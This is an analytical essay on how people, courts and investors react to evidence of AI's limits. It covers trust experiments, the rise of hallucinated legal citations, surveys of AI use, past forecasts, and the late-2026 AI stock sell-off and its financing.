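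In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, the same group found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that year that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

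A warning attached to a doubtful answer therefore helps users decide which answers to check, which a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not. These experiments measured reactions to single answers, so they do not show how trust changes over months of use or whether a correction restores it.

In a 2025 paper that combined data from several countries with six further studies, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. A higher opinion of its abilities didn't explain their receptivity. If their sense of magic and awe does, learning how a model works, including how it fails, may reduce its appeal even for tasks it does well.

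### What people infer from a single answer

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people use the answers they have seen to guess what else it can do. This works fairly well with a human expert, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. The same reasoning often fails with models because their abilities are uneven.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people guessing whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the model's chance of success, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and the predicted chance was 46%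 after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People therefore seem to infer more from a model's failures than from its successes, as in Dietvorst's experiments.

The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with what eight real models could do. If b is the belief that the model will be right, each question scores

b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

and they divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger α means that misplaced trust costs more. With α at 1, a person should use the model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with α at 99, only when it is more than 99% likely.

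| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best when errors had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high because they give people false confidence.

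The table supports a weaker conclusion, that people were about equally bad at spotting the errors of weak and strong models. This is still a problem for anyone deciding when to rely on one. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 should get for making fewer errors.

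Seeing a model answer one question can lead people to expect too much or too little of it on others. After Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of their income people would spend, participants were more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour lowered people's expectations for a hard chemistry question. Someone who sees a model miscount mugs may conclude that it can't do mathematics, even though models of the same generation have proved theorems.

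### Invented citations in court

Fake legal citations have been an unusually public kind of AI failure. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* because two lawyers had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

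Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions that found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,398 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

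(The May 2026 count is Charlotin's own. The others come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.)

The total keeps growing, but the number of new cases may have begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

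Late reporting probably explains part of this fall. The database grew by about 1,620 entries between late December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. About 230 of the new entries must therefore be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. A British count shows no decline yet. The barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 eight weeks later.

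There is also evidence against the explanation that better models caused the fall. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, inventing 6.57% of its citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake at that rate. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, and lawyers may use paid tools that search real case law.

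Courts have reacted more strongly to dishonesty than to the original mistake. By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 587 American entries that involved lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised. The largest sum, about $110,000, was in a case where the court found that deleting the fake citations but keeping the legal claims they supported amounted to a coverup. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and mostly received warnings.

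The scandal did not stop lawyers from using AI.

| Who uses AI | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas lawyers | 30% (2024) | 62% |
| Legal professionals, general-purpose tools at work | 31% (2025) | nearly 70% |
| Law-firm lawyers, at least three times a week | 27% (2025) | 47% |
| Law firms, generative AI | 28% (2025) | 41% |
| Summer associates, at work | 80% (2025) | 96% |

These figures come, in order, from the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), an industry survey reported by the ABA Journal, Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), Thomson Reuters, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The surveys used different questions, so their levels of use aren't comparable, but use rose in every one. In Texas, the most common use was legal research, the task that had gone wrong in court.

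Use might have grown even faster without the scandal. Of the Texas lawyers who avoided AI, 59% cited ethical concerns. Most others weren't put off, partly because they had only read about somebody else's failure, whereas Dietvorst's participants had seen their own tool fail. The courts also blamed the lawyers for not checking, which makes the error look avoidable with care. That is largely true of a fake case, which anyone can look up in minutes. Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client, and these are much harder to catch.

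If lawyers' use of AI roughly doubled while the number of new cases stayed level or fell, the risk per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped. Nobody can calculate that risk, because courts don't count AI-assisted filings and some fakes go unnoticed. Charlotin, who began by asking whether the problem was real, has concluded that there aren't many cases "all things considered".

Fewer people seem to check citations in science than in court, where an opponent has a strong reason to look up every one. The reader of a scientific paper seldom has such a reason. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 were to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

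### What people say and what they do

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that the American public was also using AI more while viewing it less favorably, and that trust remained low. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, but more adults expect AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one.

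NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows how quickly habits changed in 2025.

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily in personal life | 14% | 21% |
| Never use it in personal life | 51% | 38% |
| Use AI daily at work | 15% | 23% |
| Never use it at work | 58% | 45% |

National totals don't show whether the same people both distrust AI and use it, so the two groups may be partly different. It can also be reasonable to use a tool one doesn't trust. A person may ask a chatbot for a recipe but refuse to let one manage her savings, because a bad dinner does little harm. Some people also have little choice about using AI at work. Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) describes firms pushing their lawyers to adopt AI, and found that frequent users at firms had become more neutral about it even as they used it more.

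Most of the public's concern is about what AI might do if it works. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the highway around the clock, a prospect he would have little reason to fear if the trucks kept breaking down.

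These figures are weak evidence of whether people think AI is unreliable, and they don't clearly show a change over the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, almost the same as in October, but 16% of respondents said they weren't sure. Leaving them out raises the February figure to 75%, so the apparent stability may be due to the wording.

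Worries about AI's reliability and about its power can also reinforce each other. Someone may fear losing control of AI because it makes mistakes, and a mistake matters more when the system can act on it. News that a model has failed an easy test might reassure someone worried about her job and alarm someone worried about AI in hospitals. To find out which effect is larger, pollsters would need to ask about AI's reliability and its power separately.

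### How prominent forecasts turned out

Experts have also misjudged AI by generalising from its best or worst performances. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams and bet that no AI would reliably earn A's on them before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

The best-known sceptical forecast is Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It argued that the gains from scaling might already be running out, that models remained untrustworthy, and that progress would require combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The first claim was wrong, at least for the following four years. GPT-4 scored 27 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5 scored 57. The second has held up better, since the best models still make false statements and get easy questions wrong, though less often. The third is partly right,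 because today's agents use symbolic tools.

Marcus did better with narrower predictions. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would amaze people, would still make foolish mistakes and would not be AGI.

LeCun chose too easy an example of what language models can't learn. In a January 2022 interview, he said that pushing a table also moves an object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this because nobody writes it down. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year. His broader claim, that text teaches too little about the physical world, doesn't depend on the example. In 2026, models still advised people to walk to a mechanic who was waiting to inspect their tractor, leaving the tractor behind.

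Optimists have mostly been wrong about dates. In March 2023 Siqi Chen, a startup founder, wrote that he had been told GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the model still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after release.

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic put the figure for its own codebase at "more than 80%". He was roughly right about the direction but too early about the date, even for a company that builds the models.

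The claim that GPT-6 is AGI is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result in the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 supports the claim, but the model's failures in Epoch AI's trial of staff work count against it. The claim was premature if AGI means expert-level work in most fields, but it could be defended under a looser definition.

These forecasts are famous partly because they were bold, so they can't show which side is more accurate overall. Forecasts with a date and a number are more useful. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably set its end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon too low, since a model had nearly reached it before the survey closed. Readers can calculate the error once METR has measured the year's last models.

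## How evidence of limits reaches investors

Investors also have to judge how far AI will go, and their judgments affect share prices. Suppose a firm will be worth 10 units if AI becomes general and 1 unit if it doesn't. If investors give the first outcome a probability of p, the firm is worth

value = 10 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

With p at 30%, the value is 3.7. If investors lower their estimate of p to 20% after a disappointing model, the value falls to 2.8, or by about a quarter, even though the firm's sales haven't changed. The same ten-point drop causes a larger percentage loss when p is already low. The value falls by 10% if p goes from 90% to 80%, and by 47% if p goes from 10% to zero.

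Evidence of a limit lowers p only if it surprises investors. They have known for years that chatbots make things up, so another report of a chatbot inventing a court case shouldn't move a share price.

Other changes can cause the same fall while p stays at 30%.

| What changes | New value |
|---|---|
| The judged probability falls from 30% to 20% | 2.8 |
| Competitors cut the value of success from 10 units to 7 | 2.8 |
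| The firm must spend 0.9 units more for the same result | 2.8 |
| Investors' required return rises from 8% to 11% a year, with the payoff ten years away | 2.8 |

A fall in price therefore can't show by itself that investors have lost faith in the technology.

Debt makes a firm's share price more sensitive to p, the probability that AI becomes general. Suppose a firm will be worth 10 units if AI becomes general and 1 unit otherwise. If it owes 1 unit, its shareholders get 9 units in the first case and nothing in the second, so a drop in p from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the value of their shares by a third, from 2.7 units to 1.8. If it owes 2 units, its lenders lose half their money if AI does not become general, so the drop in p reduces the value of their loans too.

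Evidence of limits raises the value of a company that AI threatens. If a software company is worth 4 units without general AI and 1 unit with it, a drop in the probability of general AI from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the company's expected value from 3.1 to 3.4.

### Three shocks before the sell-off of late 2026

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million. A week later, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

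In the example, a 17% fall would mean that p had dropped from 30% to 23%. But R1 was evidence that models could do more for less money. Investors seem to have feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, or that nobody could charge much for a model if a rival gave away one nearly as good. They probably hadn't decided that models didn't work, because Apple, Meta and Salesforce, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose the same day. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day and passed its old high that summer.

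August 2025 fits the mechanism better. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, describes a run of bad news. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release of GPT-5, then talked to reporters about bubbles. The NANDA report followed, with its claim that 95% of organisations got no return. On August 19 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5%, Nvidia fell 3.5%, and the data-analysis company Palantir fell more than 9%.

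GPT-5 probably wasn't the cause, because the index set new records in the week after the model's launch on August 7. The dates fit Altman's remark and the NANDA report better. But technology shares had risen steeply since April, and investors were waiting for a speech on interest rates by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. When he hinted at a cut on August 22, the Nasdaq rose 1.9%. If evidence of limits moved prices that month, its effect was small and brief.

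In early February 2026, investors sold software shares for the opposite reason, fearing that AI might be too capable. Anthropic had just released plug-ins for its office agent, Cowork, including one for legal work. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal databases, each fell by more than 10%. The legal plug-in consisted largely of written instructions for an existing model, so it was weak evidence of new ability. Software companies also had other problems. Microsoft and SAP shares had fallen sharply in late January after disappointing results. The Remote Labor Index, on which agents still failed at nearly all freelance projects, might have reassured shareholders who feared immediate replacement.

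### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The largest fall began in early October, when several companies that build or run data centres delayed or cancelled plans to sell shares to the public. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* names Firmus Grid, AirTrunk and SB Energy. Investors moved into AI shares that seemed safer, first chipmakers and then large cloud companies, until those fell too.

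| 2026 | News | Price move |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Alphabet reports slower growth in search advertising | Alphabet −13% |
| October 30 | Intel forecasts a long slowdown in PC sales | Intel −29% |
| November 5 | Investors react to the Democrats' midterm victory | Nasdaq −5.5% |
| November 16–20 | Anthropic's shares begin trading, amid turmoil at Nvidia | Nasdaq −10%, Nvidia −23% |

The October figures come from Lang and Uberti (2026), *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. The November 5 figure comes from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and the figures for the worst week come from Croucher (2026), *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

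At its October peak the Nasdaq was up 18.7% for the year. By November 20 it was down more than 2% for the year, a fall of about 17% from the peak. By December 4 it had recovered slightly to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, roughly 12% below its record.

Two of the sharpest share price falls happened partly because AI was succeeding. Alphabet had its worst day on record after search advertising slowed, in part because people were using Google's own AI answers. Intel expected weak PC sales because AI data centres had driven up the price of memory chips. Neither fall is evidence that models are less capable than investors had thought.

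The period also had no failed launch comparable to GPT-5's. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score in the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 in November, and Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020. Epoch AI reported in October and November that leading models fell short of its standard for employees, but none of the investors and analysts in these accounts mentions that result.

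They offer many other reasons. Croucher points to ten-year US government bond yields near 5% and a Federal Reserve that was still raising rates. In the example, if the payoff is ten years away, one extra percentage point of required return cuts the firm's value by 9%. The midterm results raised fears that politicians would slow the construction of data centres. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, also resigned as chief executive in November. The board reinstated him on November 23 and the shares soared, so his departure probably accounted for some of Nvidia's loss, though it can't explain the falls in October.

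Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that no single event was responsible and that expectations had been too high. He said the price of tokens had fallen considerably since June, which suggested that demand for AI was not unlimited at any price. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's state pension fund, drew the opposite conclusion from the rising cost of renting even old AI chips. The two observations are compatible. If customers use many more tokens at a lower price, chips can stay scarce while the companies that sell tokens earn less than their investors expected.

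### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America's monthly survey is better evidence of what professional investors were thinking. It covered 169 fund managers who together managed $461 billion. According to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026), they answered from November 6 to 12, after the post-election fall but before the worst week.

The share of managers who held more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the share who held less, fell from 37% in October to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006 (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). Managers who held more than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held less.

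Their other answers were mostly about spending and debt:

- A record net 38% thought companies were investing too much.
- 52% expected at least one hyperscaler, meaning one of the giant cloud companies, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.
- 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).
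- 38% named hyperscalers' bonds as the likeliest source of a credit crisis, ahead of private lending at 30%.

Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) adds that 34% of managers called an AI bubble the biggest risk, up from 23% a month earlier. A manager can fear a bubble and still expect models to keep improving. An investor in 1999 could have been right about the internet and still lost money on it. These answers don't show what managers thought about hallucination, reliability or the chance of AGI.

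People now use the managers' answers to explain the price falls, but the managers may also have been reacting to those falls when they answered. They weren't preparing for a collapse, since only 3% predicted a recession and they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash.

### How companies pay for the data centres

Managers worried about bonds because the largest technology companies can no longer cover all their spending from their own earnings. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) cites forecasts that America's biggest technology firms will spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030. The ECB also found that free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. They are borrowing to fill the gap and keeping some of the debt off their balance sheets.

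Forecasters had expected this funding shortfall to come later. JP Morgan Chase projected that the world would need $5 trillion to $7 trillion of new data centres between 2026 and 2030, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. The bank thought hyperscalers' cash flow and high-quality bonds could probably cover the $700 billion needed in 2026. It expected the market to fall short by 2030, when the need would exceed $1.4 trillion a year.

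Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a young cloud company, and that company spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The arrangement works if customers later rent the chips. Until then, sales figures overstate demand for AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on November 18, warns that such financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

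The ECB also writes that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and that markets would be vulnerable if news about "the rate and form of AI adoption" disappointed. This warning concerns adoption rather than ability, and adoption can disappoint because models make errors or because firms are slow to reorganise. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) notes two other dangers in the review, trouble with financing and competition from cheaper models. Neither requires AI to fall short, and fear of cheaper competition drove down Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release.

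The ECB's worries shouldn't be read as a forecast. Croucher reports that the bank acknowledges hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank's warning that a change in "the AI narrative" could trigger abrupt falls, but a central bank would publish such a warning even if it thought the risk fairly small.

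Anthropic's accounts show how a company can sell far more and still worry investors. In late October its filing to go public briefly cheered the market, because revenue was soaring. A second filing, on November 2, covered the third quarter, and Fortune summarised it in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue was $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. But it had grown by about 47% over the previous quarter, compared with about 144% the quarter before. An operating profit had also turned into an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

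Anthropic's sales rose by almost half in three months, so hallucinations are not driving its customers away. The larger risk is that it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet these commitments if sales keep growing quickly, but not if growth stops because models never become reliable enough to take over whole jobs. A limit that only slows growth could therefore do serious financial damage to a company that is already very useful to its customers.

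### Marcus and Cahn on the cause

Marcus thinks the product is a large part of the problem. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on November 13, he argues that AI companies build their models in nearly the same way, so none has a lasting technical advantage and competition drives prices down. Training and running the models remain expensive. He adds that models are unreliable and that many studies have found little return for the firms that buy them. He accepts that models may be improving but doubts they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing.

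David Cahn, who invests in early-stage AI companies, acknowledges the same falls but says the technology has never been stronger. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), published on November 30, he lists advances from the previous six months in areas including chip design, circuit boards and battery research. He blames the crash on unsustainable capital spending, circular financing, and investors who bought shares only because they expected to sell them for more. He expects further falls.

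Both men think companies spent too much and that circular deals hid the overspending. They disagree about whether better models would have saved the investment.

The timing supports Cahn's account. Models did not become less reliable in October, and most measures of their ability were rising. Even Marcus names Huang's departure and the midterm elections as the events that changed the companies' fortunes. Models were unreliable throughout the boom, so their unreliability can't explain why it ended when it did.

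The limits of language models can help explain why prices had so far to fall. If firms could hand whole jobs to a model without checking its work, they would presumably pay more to use it, and the same debts would look smaller relative to revenue. In the executive survey from early 2026, most firms reported no effect on productivity. This supports Marcus's view, although slow reorganisation within firms would produce the same result.

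Cahn's evidence of progress is also imperfect, because much of it consists of demonstrations and announcements, which show what a model can do on its best attempt. Cahn stands to benefit if AI start-ups succeed, and Marcus has spent years predicting that they will fail.

Revenue over the next year or two should help show whether Cahn's or Marcus's account is right. If lenders and chipmakers stop subsidising AI companies, the companies will have to charge prices that cover their costs. Cahn's view implies that most customers would keep paying, while Marcus's implies that many would leave. Marcus dismisses Anthropic's one profitable quarter as the result of a craze for using tokens and of subsidies from Elon Musk, so he already doubts that current sales reflect what the product is worth.

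### Marcus's financial forecasts since 2023

Marcus first raised these doubts in August 2023 in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* He noted that valuations assumed markets worth trillions of dollars, while revenue from generative AI was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He wrote that the revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come", though he allowed that it could grow a thousandfold.

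The essay's warning that the revenue might not appear was wrong. If the whole industry took in $500 million a year in 2023, Anthropic alone was selling at about 136 times that rate in the third quarter of 2026.

He made more accurate predictions in his next essay: OpenAI would lose its lead, no company would have much of a technical advantage, and price wars would make profits scarce. Anthropic and Google have since caught up with OpenAI on many tests, prices have fallen, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss after one profitable quarter. Lower prices are weaker evidence of a price war than they seem, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has also dropped several-fold each year.

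Models' mistakes have not kept customers away. *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (The Star, May 2025) summarised Gary Marcus's view that generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. A few months later, firms began adopting coding agents on a large scale.

His timing of the market was poor. In September 2025, after Oracle's shares jumped on news of its deal with OpenAI, he called the moment "peak bubble". Marcus (2026) points out in *Game over, man?* that Oracle had fallen about 61% since then. The forecast was impressive for Oracle but 13 months early for the market as a whole. The Nasdaq was at about 22,000 when he made the call and rose by roughly a quarter before it fell. On December 4, 2026, after the sell-off, it was still about 10% higher than when he made the call.

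Marcus acknowledges part of this. He wrote in November that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He said he had always thought the economics made no sense, but couldn't say when investors would notice. This is a fair defence of his reasoning, but a crash forecast without a date is hard to test, because it will look right after any large fall.

His latest claim, that the bubble has popped, is tied to a specific date, so it can be proved wrong. Prices fell sharply in the week after he made it, then partly recovered. He also doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares during a crash, but the company went ahead on November 19 with the largest public offering in history.

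### Bond yields around model releases

Any single fall in prices has too many possible causes to isolate one. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, tried to get round this by looking at US government bond yields around many model releases by leading companies and averaging the results. If the release dates are unrelated to other financial news, the effects of other causes should roughly cancel out.

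They chose bonds because interest rates depend on how rich people expect to be. In a simple economic model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. If people expect AI to make everyone rich, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer higher rates to attract them. The same should happen if they expect AI to kill everyone. So if a new model makes either outcome more likely, long-term rates should rise.

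In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on long-term government and corporate bonds fell around AI model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Under a simple economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. An updated version of the paper (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern across 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. The declines were concentrated around releases after which a crowd of forecasters expected faster AI progress, so disappointment with the AI models is an unlikely explanation.

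*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests an alternative, that AI makes people save more as a precaution and improves the outlook for government budgets. Both would lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi report that changes in uncertainty about growth don't seem to drive their results, which is evidence against one form of precautionary saving. But their model treats the whole economy as a single consumer, so it can't represent a worker who saves because she thinks AI will make the country richer but eliminate her own job.

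Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, raises a more basic doubt. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases, 24 of them proprietary and 23 open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median proprietary release, which confirms the original finding. But they rose by about the same amount around the median open release, and the effect across all releases was close to zero.

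Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently, or the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. The 47 windows total 1,457 trading days in a period of about 700, so an average day belongs to two of them. Björkegren separates the overlapping effects with a regression that assumes they add up. The original estimates are also suspiciously large. Together they imply that a few releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

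He also found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases than around proprietary ones, as they did after DeepSeek's, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

In any case, the change in yields has little effect on share prices. A fall of 0.1 points in the required return would raise the value of the firm in the example by about 1%. Both studies also look at releases, most of which were advances. To measure how investors respond to evidence of limits, researchers would need a list of dated failures, such as poor test results or disappointing launches, and the share prices of companies that gain or lose from each.

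### How a shortage of money could slow progress

Prices can also affect the technology. AI companies have made much of their progress by using more computing power, and they need outside money to buy it. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about three years. If the rate halved to 2.5×, it would take five years. If budgets stopped growing and companies relied only on chips improving at their recent pace, it would take more than 11 years.

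An outsider might easily mistake such a slowdown for a limit of language models. New models would improve less, investors would lower their estimate of p, and companies would find it still harder to raise money. Anyone using slower progress as evidence against the approach would first need to check whether computing power kept growing.

Start-ups are the most exposed. When funding became scarce in 2022, software companies survived by cutting staff. Cahn argues that AI start-ups have few staff to cut because nearly all their spending goes on chips, so they will have to sell shares at a much lower price than before or go bankrupt. He also thinks that many venture funds used up their budgets in 2026 and may have little left to rescue these companies.

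Cutting spending on AI may not slow progress proportionally, because companies that can't buy more chips have a stronger reason to find methods that need fewer. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, thinks slower spending would make the boom last longer. Croucher also recalls the telecom companies of the late 1990s, many of which went bankrupt after building more network than anyone needed. Demand eventually caught up, and the networks were put to use. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, since optical fibre lasts for decades and companies usually replace AI chips within several years.

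So far the shortage has mainly affected the companies that build and rent out data centres. Investors have largely stopped buying new shares in small cloud companies, according to Institutional Investor, and even Meta has to pay more to borrow. Marcus reports that one cloud company, Nscale, had taken on more commitments than it could handle. Nvidia, which had invested in many of its customers, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

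There is little sign yet that the leading laboratories have had to slow down. Anthropic raised money during the worst week. It is also too early to see an effect on companies that pursue other approaches. LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence had raised billions before October, and AMD had already agreed to buy World Labs. These companies might gain if investors concluded that language models were a dead end. But investors who are afraid of losing money on AI may not distinguish one kind from another, and companies with no product will find it harder to persuade them than a company that sells $17 billion of AI in a quarter.
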